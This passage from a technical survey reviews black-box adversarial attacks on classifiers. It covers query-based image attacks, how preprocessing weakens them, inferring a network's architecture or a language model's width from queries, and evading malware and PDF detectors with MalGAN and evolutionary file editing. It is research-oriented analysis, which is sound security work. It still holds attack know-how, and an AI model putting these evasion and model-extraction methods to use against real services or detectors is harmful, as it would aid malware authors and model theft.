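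g = (1/σn) · Σᵢ δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

F is the probability of the label the attacker wants, δᵢ is a random pattern, and σ is its strength. The patterns come in opposite pairs. Ilyas and colleagues used n = 50 regardless of the image's size. The gradient estimate is rough, but they need only the sign of each component for projected gradient descent.

"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" (2018) defines black-box access as the ability to submit any input and see the probabilities of all labels. Since many real services offer less, it also defines three stricter settings. The attacker has a limited number of queries in the first, sees scores for only the top few labels in the second, and sees labels without scores in the third.

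If the wanted label isn't among those the target returns, the attacker has no score to improve. When the target returns scores for only some labels, the attack therefore starts from a photograph of the wanted class and gradually moves it toward the original picture while keeping the wanted label on the list. When the target returns no scores, the attacker makes 50 noisy copies of the image and uses the share that keep the wanted label as a score. The label is probably more secure if 40 copies keep it than if ten do. But each gradient estimate then takes about 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries instead of 50.

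The table shows the results for targeted attacks on Inception v3 that changed each pixel by at most 0.05. In the last two rows, the target returned only its top label. The right-hand column, which is not in the paper, gives the cost of the queries at $2.40 per 1,000, the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for one of Clarifai's services.

| Setting | Feedback | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
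|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited queries | All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Partial scores | Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Labels only | Top label | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

At the same price, ZOO's 384,000 queries would cost about $920, for an attack that was only untargeted. The type of feedback matters a great deal, since taking away the last score made the attack more than 50 times as expensive. But the "limited" setting was not very strict. Ilyas and colleagues allowed up to a million queries and reported how many the attack used.

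They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels general photographs. They had already described this attack in *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier version of the work. The service returned a varying number of labels, with scores that were not probabilities, and the full set of labels was not public. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced a picture of skiers that the service labeled "dog" with a score of 91%. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1, twice the limit in the other tests. This attacker knew very little about the target and had to get past whatever preprocessing Google used, but the paper shows only this one picture and gives no success rate or query count for the service.

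### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, needed no scores and did not estimate a gradient. Most attacks start from the original image and change it until the label is wrong. Their Boundary Attack starts with a wrong label and works back toward the original:

1. Start from an image that the target already gives a wrong label. Random noise will do, or a picture of the wanted class if the attack is targeted.
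2. Make a small random change that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and query the target.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step toward the original and query again. Keep the new image only if its label is wrong too.
4. Adjust the size of the steps and repeat. If about half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, the boundary is roughly flat at that scale. If far fewer do, the moves are too large.

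The attacker has an adversarial example from the first step onward, so a success rate would mean little, and the attack is judged by how close the image gets to the original. On ResNet-50, the final changes were about as small as those of the best white-box attacks, but reaching them took an average of 1.2 million queries per image. An attacker can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries the picture looked like a cat, with no visible trace of the Dalmatian it had started from, but the network still labeled it a Dalmatian.

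Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's models, one that recognizes more than 500 brands and another that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. It succeeded on the examples they show, five for each model. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most of the changes had a mean square between 0.001 and 0.01, compared with about 0.0000001 on ImageNet, so typical pixel changes were at least a hundred times larger. Some of the pictures had slightly visible noise.

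Before attacking, Brendel and colleagues cropped each picture to a square and shrank it to 100 × 100 pixels. This made the search much easier, because the shrunken picture has only 30,000 color values, compared with about three million for a 1,000 × 1,000 photograph. They therefore showed that Clarifai could mislabel a small altered square. Getting a full-size photograph past the service is harder.

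### What the attackers knew and what they could do

None of these attacks uses the target's training data, architecture or training procedure. The attackers knew the task, and on the public datasets they also knew the labels. The attacks differ on the other items on the checklist.

| Attack | Preprocessing in the experiments | Queries per image | Feedback | Live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local search | Normalized arrays, cropped to 224 × 224 for ImageNet | Up to about 80,000 on ImageNet | Probability of the correct label, and the ranking | None |
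| ZOO | Arrays in the network's own size | 384,000 on ImageNet | All probabilities | None |
| Evolution strategies | None described for ImageNet, Google's unknown | 11,550 to 2.7 million (median) | All probabilities, one, or none | Google Cloud Vision |
| Boundary Attack | None described for ImageNet, pictures shrunk in advance for Clarifai | 1.2 million to converge on ResNet-50 | Top label | Two Clarifai models |

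The papers discuss queries and feedback openly and at length, but they cover preprocessing far less. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) describes a service as a preprocessor followed by a network, and notes that earlier black-box work typically had no preprocessor. A user who submits an input x to a service receives f(t(x)), where t is the preprocessor and f is the network, but most of the experiments attacked f(x).

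Some later papers state the assumption that the attacker knows the preprocessing. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) attacks programs that detect faked videos. Its black-box attacker doesn't know the classifier's architecture or parameters and can only query it for probabilities, but does know how the detection pipeline works and which face tracker it uses to find the part of the frame to classify.

### A change that disappears

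The classifier from the first section computes s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ from four pixels. Suppose its owner accepts pictures of 4 × 4 pixels and shrinks them to 2 × 2 by keeping the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 block. In one such picture, those pixels are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, so the score is 0.9 and the classifier gives label A a probability of 71%.

Now the attacker changes the second pixel in the top row from 0.6 to 1.0, the maximum. The preprocessor discards that pixel, so the classifier still receives 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 and returns 71%. The same happens with 12 of the 16 pixels. An attack like ZOO, with two queries per pixel, would use 32 queries to estimate one gradient, and from 24 of them the attacker would learn only that some pixels don't affect the result.

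An attacker who can't tell which pixels count also ends up changing the image more. In the first section, changing the four pixels by 0.2 each was enough to flip the label. That moves the image a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.4. Changing all 16 pixels by 0.2 has the same effect on the label but moves the image 0.8.

Other preprocessors also hide changes. Many resizing methods average neighboring pixels, so raising one and lowering the next by the same amount can cancel out. Quantization, which rounds values to a fixed number of levels, removes changes too small to move a value to another level. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Each of these steps turns many different pictures into the same one before they reach the classifier. This is especially bad for decision-based attacks, which probe the boundary by comparing the labels of nearly identical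 pictures.

### Measuring the loss

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) tested how much preprocessing affects query attacks. They put common preprocessors in front of a ResNet-18 for ImageNet and attacked it with four decision-based methods, including the Boundary Attack. Each attack had 5,000 queries per picture. They measured the average Euclidean distance between the original and adversarial pictures, where a smaller distance means a stronger attack.

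Their main result is that a single preprocessor can make an attack up to seven times less effective, raising the distance from 3.7 to 28.5. The 28.5 comes from the attack's default settings. With the best settings they found, the distance was 16.5, still more than four times the distance without preprocessing. The table shows tuned results for HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the boundary from labels and is usually the strongest of the methods. The right-hand column gives results for versions of the attack that use knowledge of the preprocessor.

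| Step before the classifier | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1024 × 1024 to 224 × 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| The same, averaging (bicubic) | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| The same, averaging (bilinear) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 8 bits (256 levels) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Round to 4 bits (16 levels) | 9.7 | 3.1 |
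| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The third row fits the small example well. Going from 4 × 4 to 2 × 2 halves each side and doubles the distance. Going from 1024 to 224 divides each side by 4.57, and the distance grew by a factor of 4.58. For pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, the sides shrink by a factor of 2.29 and the distance grew by 2.25. The unaware attack seems to have found much the same adversarial pattern as before while also changing pixels that the classifier never received.

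Rounding to 8 bits is the mildest step in the table apart from cropping, and every common image format does it. With HopSkipJump's default settings, rounding alone raised the distance to 29.1. An attacker can reverse most of that increase by tuning, but would first have to notice the problem. Extra queries did not help much. In tests of another attack with up to 50,000 queries, the distance stopped falling after about 10,000, and the version unaware of the preprocessing never caught up with the aware one.

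### Using the knowledge

For cropping and resizing, an attacker who knows the preprocessor can avoid it. In the 4 × 4 example, the attacker sends pictures that are already 2 × 2, which the preprocessor leaves alone, and attacks the four pixels directly. Afterwards the attacker puts the four altered values back in their places in the original picture and leaves the other 12 pixels untouched. For resizing in general, the last step is

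x′ = x + M⁺(z′ − z)

The matrix M shrinks the large picture x to a small one, z, and z′ is the altered version of z. The pseudo-inverse of M, written M⁺, gives the smallest change to x that produces z′ after shrinking.

Rounding and compression are harder to avoid because the attacker can't search freely among pictures that have already gone through them. Instead, the attacker applies the preprocessor to each test picture before sending it, so that the queries test only changes that survive preprocessing. The attacker then uses a smooth approximation of the preprocessor to map the estimated gradient back to the original picture.

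As the table shows, knowing the preprocessor restored the attack fully for cropping, almost fully for methods that keep single pixels, and only partly for methods that average them. Even an attacker who knows the preprocessor can't close all of that last gap, because if each small pixel is the average of four large ones, raising it by 0.1 means raising all four by 0.1, which doubles the Euclidean distance. With JPEG compression, the attack that took the preprocessor into account did better than the attack on the network alone. Sitawarin and colleagues don't explain this, but the network may be easier to fool on compressed pictures.

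They conclude that getting the preprocessor right matters more than using a stronger attack. This is clearly true for resizing, where the weakest attack with knowledge of the preprocessor reached a smaller distance (5.8) than the best attack without it (16.5). It isn't true for cropping, where the Boundary Attack reached 4.6 with knowledge of the crop and HopSkipJump reached 4.2 without it. The benefit of this knowledge can also be modest when a system applies several steps in sequence. For a targeted attack on a system that shrank, cropped and then rounded pictures to 8 bits, knowledge of all three steps lowered the distance only from 122.4 to 97.9.

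### Finding the preprocessor by queries

The attacker in this paper starts out not knowing the preprocessor and identifies it by guessing and checking:

1. Find two pictures that differ by one level in a single color value but get different labels. Starting from any two pictures with different labels, this takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a preprocessor. Without querying the target, alter both pictures in ways that this preprocessor would erase.
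3. Send the altered pictures to the target. If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly what it received before, and both labels stay the same. If the guess is wrong, part of the alteration gets through. Because both pictures lie right at the boundary, at least one label will probably change.
4. Repeat with new alterations until a coincidence is unlikely, or move on to the next guess.

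In the 4 × 4 example, an attacker who guesses that the system keeps the top-left pixels would scramble the other 12. If the system keeps the bottom-right pixels instead, the scrambling changes everything the classifier receives.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models from HuggingFace, a website where developers share models, because most of them come with a description of their preprocessing against which the answer can be checked. Each test covered ten randomly chosen ImageNet classifiers. On average, identifying a crop took 52 queries, and identifying the quality setting of JPEG compression took 70. Identifying a resizing step took 632 when the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, though the number varied widely. It took only 49 when the attacker considered just the sizes and methods that at least two models used.

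The last figure shows that the attacker in the experiment still has some prior knowledge. In the paper's threat model, the attacker "knows nothing else about the system" beyond its answers to queries. But the short list of guesses comes from knowing how developers usually build image classifiers, for example that a ResNet typically resizes pictures to 256 × 256 and then crops them to 224 × 224. The method can't identify a preprocessor that isn't on the list. The attack that avoids resizing also needs a target that accepts pictures of any size, as the threat model assumes.

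Even so, preprocessing seems to be among the easiest things for an attacker to find out. It takes a few hundred queries, once per system, whereas these attacks use thousands on each picture. The experiments of 2016 to 2018 on bare networks probably overstated how well the published attacks would work on a complete system. They were a better guide to what an attacker could achieve after studying the system, at least if the system used common preprocessing and accepted unlimited queries.

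### Whole pipelines in later work

Some researchers now attack the preprocessor and the classifier together. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, which came out shortly before the work of Sitawarin and colleagues, did this for resizing in a decision-based setting. It found that most defenses against attacks on the resizing step fail when the attacker can also exploit weaknesses in the classifier.

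Transfer attacks also face unknown preprocessing, but they have no queries to help work it out. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) points out that earlier attacks on face recognition assumed the same preprocessing for the surrogate and the target, even when they varied the images to improve transfer. Its attack averages the loss over several preprocessors, which crop the picture with different face detectors or resize it with different methods. The idea is that a change that still works after many of them should also work after an unknown one.

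This kind of testing has not become routine. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) still describes steps such as image compression as "often overlooked", although they can greatly weaken adversarial examples. Among benchmarks, the one by Li and colleagues leaves the target's preprocessing unknown, but the four cases in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* differ only in dataset and architecture.

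## Guessing the network family from its answers

An attacker who can use queries to work out how a service crops its pictures may also be able to use them to learn about the network behind it. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues used queries to infer a network's number of layers, its training algorithm and even which part of the dataset it was trained on. They also measured how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker fool the target.

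### A classifier of classifiers

Their method trains a classifier, the metamodel, whose inputs are other classifiers' answers. They developed it on MNIST, where a network takes only about five minutes to train:

1. Choose the attributes to predict. Oh and colleagues chose 12. Eight describe the architecture, such as the number of convolutional layers (two, three or four) and whether the network uses max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each small block. Two describe the training procedure and two the training data.
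2. Train many networks with different combinations of these attributes. They trained 10,000, dropped those with less than 98% accuracy, and combined some of the others into ensembles, which made 11,282 classifiers.
3. Send the same 100 digit images to each classifier and record the ten probabilities it returns for each image, 1,000 numbers in all.
4. Train the metamodel to predict the attributes from these numbers. It learned from 5,000 of the classifiers.
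5. Send the same 100 images to the target and give its answers to the metamodel. Another 1,000 classifiers from the collection served as targets.

In step 4, the attacker looks for the metamodel parameters θ that minimize

E_f[ Σₐ J(m_θᵃ(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀₀)), yᵃ) ]

Here f is one of the 5,000 classifiers, E_f is the average over all of them, and x₁ to x₁₀₀ are the queries. The metamodel's prediction for attribute a is m_θᵃ, the true value is yᵃ, and J is the loss. This is ordinary supervised training, except that each training example is a classifier instead of a picture.

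A second version designs the query as well. The attacker keeps all the training networks fixed and adjusts the pixels of a single image x to minimize

E_f[ J(f(x), yᵃ) ]

To detect max pooling, the attacker looks for an image that networks label "1" if they use it and "0" if they don't. Finding the image requires the gradients of the training networks, but the attacker then only has to send it to the target and read the predicted digit. Each image covers one attribute, so predicting all 12 takes 12 queries. A third version combines the first two, adjusting 100 query images and the metamodel together.

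### What the answers reveal

The table gives the share of correct predictions, in percent.

| Queries and feedback | All 12 attributes | Max pooling | Number of convolutional layers | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 34.9 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 100 ordinary digits, all probabilities | 73.4 | 94.9 | 67.1 | 71.8 |
| 100 ordinary digits, labels ranked by probability | 69.7 | 90.8 | 63.0 | 65.3 |
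| 100 ordinary digits, least likely label | 54.4 | 73.6 | 48.9 | 53.6 |
| 100 ordinary digits, top label | 39.5 | 58.8 | 38.9 | 36.1 |
| One designed image per attribute, top label | 52.7 | 94.8 | 54.5 | 45.7 |
| 100 designed images, all probabilities | 80.1 | 99.5 | 80.3 | 79.3 |

Given a network's output probabilities, the metamodel could predict which of seven portions of MNIST the network had trained on. Its predictions were right 90.0% of the time when the inputs were ordinary digits, compared with 14.3% by chance.

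Oh and colleagues' claim that 100 single-label answers reveal a great deal holds for the least likely label, which a service would have little reason to return. With the top label, which services do return, the metamodel scored less than five points above chance. All the networks were at least 98% accurate, so they agreed on almost every digit. Designed images partly solve this problem because they can make accurate networks disagree, but they look nothing like digits, so an operator who watches the queries might notice them.

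### Five families of ImageNet networks

Training thousands of ImageNet networks was impractical, so Oh and colleagues downloaded 19 from five families: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalization (a step that rescales values between layers), ResNet and DenseNet. In each trial, they set aside one network from each family as targets and trained the metamodel on the other 14, using ordinary photographs as queries. The metamodel identified the correct family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance.

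They then altered 100 photographs almost invisibly. An attacker who didn't know the family crafted the changes on one network from each of the five families, and the targets misclassified 82.2% of the photographs. An attacker who used the metamodel's guess crafted them on networks from the predicted family, which raised the rate to 85.7%. An attacker who was told the family reached 86.2%, and a white-box attacker reached 100%.

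These rates include wrong answers the target would have given without an attack. The five families misclassified about 31% of the unaltered photographs on average. If those photographs stayed misclassified, the attacks caused errors on about 74%, 79% and 80% of the photographs that were classified correctly before the attack.

Inferring the family therefore helped the attacker almost as much as being told it would have, but the gain was only 3.5 points. A breakdown by family, in percent misclassified, helps explain the small gain. The last column averages the paper's separate figures for the four other families.

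| Target's family | No attack | Surrogates from all five families | Surrogates from the target's family | Surrogates from one other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38 | 70 | 64 | 59 |
| VGG | 32 | 93 | 96 | 67 |
| VGG with batch normalization | 28 | 93 | 95 | 72 |
| ResNet | 30 | 75 | 87 | 55 |
| DenseNet | 29 | 80 | 90 | 52 |

An attacker who "didn't know" the network family could include a network from each of the five candidate families and be certain to cover the right one. Knowing the family gave little advantage over this approach. It gave a large advantage over betting on a single family at random, which would have averaged about 66%, roughly 20 points less than an attacker who knew the family.

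The benefit also varied by family. It was 12 points for ResNet and 10 for DenseNet, but for SqueezeNet the attacker did better by ignoring the family. The collection had only two SqueezeNets, so when one was the target, the attacker had only the other to use as a surrogate from that family.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, also found that an attacker with many surrogates gains little from querying the target to choose among them. They gave the attacker about 45 ImageNet networks, none with an architecture like the target's. They scored each way of choosing a surrogate by how small the changes to the pictures could be, with 1 matching a white-box attack and 0 matching a query-based attack with 2,000 queries per picture.

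| How the attacker chose the surrogate | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 |
| Most similar to the target in its answers to 200 photographs | 0.18 |
| Best at fooling the attacker's other networks, for each picture | 0.38 |
| Both criteria combined | 0.40 |
| Best possible choice for each picture | 0.52 |

The 200 queries helped a good deal compared with a random choice, but they added only 0.02 for an attacker who had first tested the surrogates on one another. This comparison excludes surrogates from the target's own family, where Oh and colleagues found the largest gains.

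### When access becomes knowledge

The attacker in the ImageNet experiment starts without knowing the target's architecture, but after 100 queries knows its family nine times out of ten. Describing this attacker as having "no knowledge of the architecture" is therefore wrong by the time the attacker crafts the first adversarial example. Any label that covers only starting knowledge understates what an attacker can know after sending queries.

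As with identifying a preprocessor, the attacker needs to make the queries for this conversion only once per target, and can then craft any number of adversarial examples on surrogates.

The attacker in Oh and colleagues' experiments never obtained the parameters, and the white-box attack was still about 14 points better, so their results don't quite support their conclusion that it is "hard to draw a line between white box and black box models". But the distinction can disappear when the target is a public network. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, collected 35 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and made about 1,000 variants of them, for example by compressing the input pictures or pruning some of the weights. An attacker who held the whole collection could usually identify which of the 35 a target came from with at most five ordinary photographs, seeing only the top label for each.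 If the target is an unmodified copy, the attacker then has its exact parameters and can run a white-box attack.

Labels worked much better here than in the MNIST experiment. Photographs in 1,000 categories are harder to classify than digits, so even good networks disagree about some of them. Maho and colleagues also chose each query to rule out as many of the remaining candidates as possible. But their method identifies only a network the attacker already has, or a close variant of one.

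### Knowledge the attacker needs first

The metamodel learns from networks that resemble the target, so here too the attacker has to know roughly what the target is like before sending any queries. In the main MNIST test, the targets came from the same collection as the training networks, with the same range of attributes and the same digits. In the ImageNet test, the attacker knew that the target belonged to one of five families and had been trained on ImageNet.

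Oh and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving some kinds of network out of the metamodel's training set and measuring how much of its advantage over chance remained. If chance is 35%, for example, a drop in accuracy from 75% on familiar targets to 67% on unfamiliar ones shrinks the advantage from 40 points to 32, so 80% of it remains. When the metamodel had seen only networks with two or three layers of each type and the targets had four, 81% of the advantage remained with designed queries. When the targets used an unfamiliar training algorithm and batch size (the number of examples processed at each training step), 70% remained. The metamodel can therefore handle some unfamiliar design choices, but every network in these tests was trained on MNIST.

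The method nearly stopped working when the target network had been trained on unfamiliar data. In *DREAM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a metamodel on networks that classified cartoons into seven categories. It predicted the attributes of other networks trained on cartoons with about 80% accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 40%, the level expected from guessing, for networks that had learned the same categories from photographs or sketches.

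They then built a method for an attacker who knows the target's labels but not its training images. The attacker trains networks on several other styles of picture and looks for patterns in their answers that don't depend on the style. For the photograph, cartoon and sketch networks, this brought accuracy to between 49% and 52%. The attacker recovered only about a quarter to a third of the advantage of having the right training data.

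Even a rough guess at the architecture may help an attacker copy a network's behavior. In one test, Li and colleagues used queries to train copies of a digit network. The copy was 62.8% accurate with the inferred architecture, compared with 45.9% for a random architecture and 68.5% for the target's own. These figures don't measure how well adversarial examples transfer from the copy to the target.

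### Architecture without look-alike networks

Some newer attacks use the mathematical structure of the target instead of a collection of similar networks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to commercial language models. In its last step, such a model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a raw score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. There are far more than h scores, so they can't all vary independently.

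Suppose a model has two internal numbers, a and b, and produces the four scores a, b, a + b and a − b. For every input, the third score is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference. With enough answers, the attacker can see that only two quantities vary freely, and concludes that h = 2.

Carlini and colleagues used the same reasoning on a larger scale to find h, the width of a model. They confirmed that h was 1,024 in OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 in babbage, and recovered the value for gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200. The attack relied on services that returned probabilities and let users adjust the scores of chosen words. OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make it harder. Width is one attribute among many, but the attacker needed no similar models to find it.

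*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went much further on simpler networks. Its attack recovers the number of layers, the width of each layer and the parameters. It applies to fully connected networks whose neurons output zero when their sum is negative and otherwise pass the sum on unchanged.

In one version, the attacker guesses the width of a layer and continues recovering weights as if the guess were right. If the guess is ten neurons and the layer has eight, every list of weights recovered for the next layer ends in two zeros, because the two extra neurons don't exist and can't affect the output. The attacker corrects the width to eight and moves on to the next layer.

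For such a network, queries alone can give a black-box attacker white-box knowledge. But Shen and colleagues' attack requires a target that accepts any numbers as input and returns its raw outputs with 64-bit precision. An image service that takes ordinary picture files and returns labels or rounded probabilities doesn't meet these conditions.

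## Malware detectors whose features the attacker knew

An image classifier of any architecture takes pixels as input, and an attacker can see the same pixels. The input to a malware detector depends on which features its developers chose to compute from each file. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) sorts the features used for Windows programs into twelve kinds, including raw bytes, readable text, network traffic and the system functions that a program calls.

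Ling and colleagues write a detector as f(φ(z)), where z is the program, φ extracts the features and f is the model. The extractor φ hardly varies for images, but for programs it can use any mixture of the twelve kinds of features, and they say that a black-box attacker cannot know which.

Not knowing φ causes two problems. The attacker may edit the file without changing any of its features, much as an image service's preprocessing may discard an altered pixel. An attacker who has worked out a less suspicious list of features also still has to build a working program that has them. Image attackers rarely face the second problem, because the altered pixels already form an image.

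### MalGAN

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) assumes that the attacker knows which features the target detector uses. The detector's input is a list of 160 ones and zeros, one for each system function (API) it considers. A 1 means that the program calls that function.

Their attack, MalGAN, adapts the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other. One network, the generator, takes a malicious program's list m and ten random numbers, which let it produce different versions of the same program. It outputs a list o of 160 numbers between 0 and 1. Rounding these gives a list o′ of ones and zeros, and the adversarial example is

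m′ = m OR o′

A feature is on in m′ if it is on in either m or o′. With five features, suppose m = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and o = (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7). Then o′ = (0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and m′ = (1, 1, 0, 1, 1). Two functions have been added, and both of the original ones remain even though the generator gave them low values. Hu and Tan chose this rule because removing a call can break the program. For example, malware that no longer calls "WriteFile" can't write files in the normal way.

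The other network is a surrogate, D, which estimates the probability that a list belongs to malware. Each training round has four steps:

1. The generator alters a batch of malicious programs.
2. The attacker sends these and a batch of benign programs to the target and records its labels.
3. The surrogate adjusts its weights to match the labels, by lowering L_D = −E_benign[log(1 − D(x))] − E_malware[log D(x)]. The two averages cover the programs that the target called benign and malicious, whatever they really are.
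4. The generator adjusts its weights to lower L_G = E[log D(max(m, o))], so that the surrogate finds its programs less suspicious. The maximum replaces OR here because rounding would block the gradient.

The surrogate therefore keeps learning how the target labels the generator's current output, which seems to have mattered a great deal. Hu and Tan also trained an ordinary surrogate to imitate a random forest, a detector that takes a vote among many decision trees, and attacked it with an older gradient method. The random forest still caught 90.96% of the altered test programs. That attacker also knew all 160 features, so knowing them was not enough to succeed.

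### Detection rates before and after

Hu and Tan downloaded 180,000 programs from a sharing website, about 30% of them malicious. In one arrangement, the attacker and the detector trained on the same 80% of the programs, and in the other, each trained on a separate 40%. The table shows the share of malicious test programs that each type of detector caught.

| Detector | Same data, before | Same data, after | Separate data, before | Separate data, after |
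|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Vote among all five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

Without the target's training data, the attacker did at most about two percentage points worse. The attacker's separate data came from the same website as the target's, so the two sets were still a close match. Hu and Tan expect a real attacker's data to partly overlap with the target's, because both sides collect some of their programs from public sources.

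Retraining the detector didn't help for long. Ten times in a row, a random forest retrained on MalGAN's adversarial examples caught all of them, but its detection rate fell back to zero after MalGAN was trained for one more pass.

### What MalGAN's attacker was given

The paper states that the attacker knows what kind of features the detector uses. In the experiments, the attacker also knew the exact features, because the generator and the surrogate used the same 160 functions as the target.

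Hu and Tan argue that an attacker could discover the features by experiment. A Windows program contains a table of the outside functions it uses. The attacker could replace the names in a benign program's table with names typical of malware, do the reverse for malware, and see whether the detector's verdicts change. This could show that the detector uses the table. Finding out which 160 functions count would be much harder, because changing one name will seldom change a verdict. In their experiments, Hu and Tan skip this step and start with the full list.

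The attacker also needed many labels. Hu and Tan don't say how many, but their set-up allows a rough estimate. With shared data, the attacker trained on about 108,000 programs, including some 32,000 malicious ones. Against the random forest, the detection rate approached zero around the 40th pass. If the generator altered every malicious program once per pass, the attacker needed about 1.3 million labels for the altered malicious programs alone, roughly 200 times as many as Papernot and colleagues needed for their surrogate of MetaMind's classifier. That may be feasible for someone who owns a copy of the antivirus program, as Hu and Tan assume when they discuss retraining, but the operator of an online service would probably notice.

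Finally, MalGAN produced lists of features, not programs. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper on attacks that alter Windows programs, notes the difficulty of keeping the file valid and the malware working. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), however, gives some support to the add-only rule. It treats MalGAN as a realistic attack on PDF detectors because an attacker can add the corresponding objects to a real file. But MalGAN's loss does not limit how many features the generator adds.

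### Criticism and an improved version

In *Poster: Training GANs to Generate Adversarial Examples Against Malware Classification*, Labaca Castro, Schmitt and Dreo Rodosek objected that MalGAN relies on strong assumptions, including that the attacker can "fully identify the feature space". The antivirus company Avira called the same attacker "greybox", because the attacker knows the features but not the type of model.

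MalGAN has also been hard to reproduce in at least one case. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) reports a test in which the detector correctly classified every adversarial example made with the original generator design. GANs are known to be unstable to train, and Hu and Tan had seen some instability themselves.

In *Improved MalGAN* (2019), Kawai and colleagues removed some of the assumptions. Their attacker and detector built their lists of functions from different training files, so the attacker no longer had the detector's exact list. According to *Notes on the paper "Improved MalGAN"*, a reader's summary, the detector trained on 36,265 malicious and 26,127 clean programs, while the attacker had one malicious program and 44 clean ones.

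The attack could still evade detection, more easily against a neural network than against a random forest. Using more functions as features made evasion easier, but the altered programs then called an unrealistic number of them. A penalty on large changes reduced that number to about 250 after 30 passes but made training less stable. Kawai and colleagues changed the features, the data and the design of the networks together, so their results can't show how much knowing the exact list of features had helped the attacker. Their attacker also still knew that the detector used function calls as features.

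### Changing real files with scores

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, had already attacked detectors by editing malicious PDF files. One target was a reimplementation of PDFrate, the detector that Šrndić and Laskov had studied. The other was Hidost, which its developers had designed to resist evasion. A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. PDFrate measures properties such as the number of fonts and the positions of pages, while Hidost checks which of 6,087 paths exist in the tree.

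The attack imitates evolution. It makes 48 copies of a malicious file and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces objects in each, taking new objects from three benign PDFs. Each copy then goes to the detector, which returns a score, and to a sandbox, a virtual machine that opens the file and records whether it still contacts the same internet addresses. For PDFrate, which flags files that score above 0.5, a copy's fitness is

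fitness = 0.5 − score, if the file still behaves maliciously

A file that no longer behaves maliciously gets the lowest possible fitness. The attack keeps the fittest copies and edits them again, for up to 20 generations. A positive fitness means that the file has evaded the detector. One file started with a score of 0.998, or a fitness of −0.498. Inserting some ordinary pages raised its font count from 0 to 70 and lowered its score to 0.43, which raised its fitness to 0.07.

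The attack succeeded on all 500 files against both detectors, taking an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and five for Hidost. It produced 2,859 files that evaded Hidost, and 2,098 of them had lost at least one feature, so an attacker who can test whether a file still works doesn't need MalGAN's rule of only adding features.

Xu and colleagues assumed the attacker had "rough knowledge" of the features, though not a list of them. They attacked two detectors that examine a PDF's object tree, so their attack edits the tree. Against a detector that examines the scripts inside a PDF, they say, the attack would have to edit the scripts instead.

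Xu and colleagues also tested each detector on the files that had evaded the other. Files made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, but files made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. They attribute the gap to the features. Changing the paths that Hidost checks also changes PDFrate's counts, whereas adding pages and fonts changes the counts but has little effect on the paths. Šrndić and Laskov had not tested an attacker who lacked the features, and these results suggest how badly such an attacker can do without feedback from the target. But the detectors also differed in their models and training files, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

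### Changing real files with accept or reject

Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the scores might defeat their attack. Dang, Huang and Chang tested this in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017), using the same 500 files and two detectors. The detectors now reported only whether they accepted or rejected each file.

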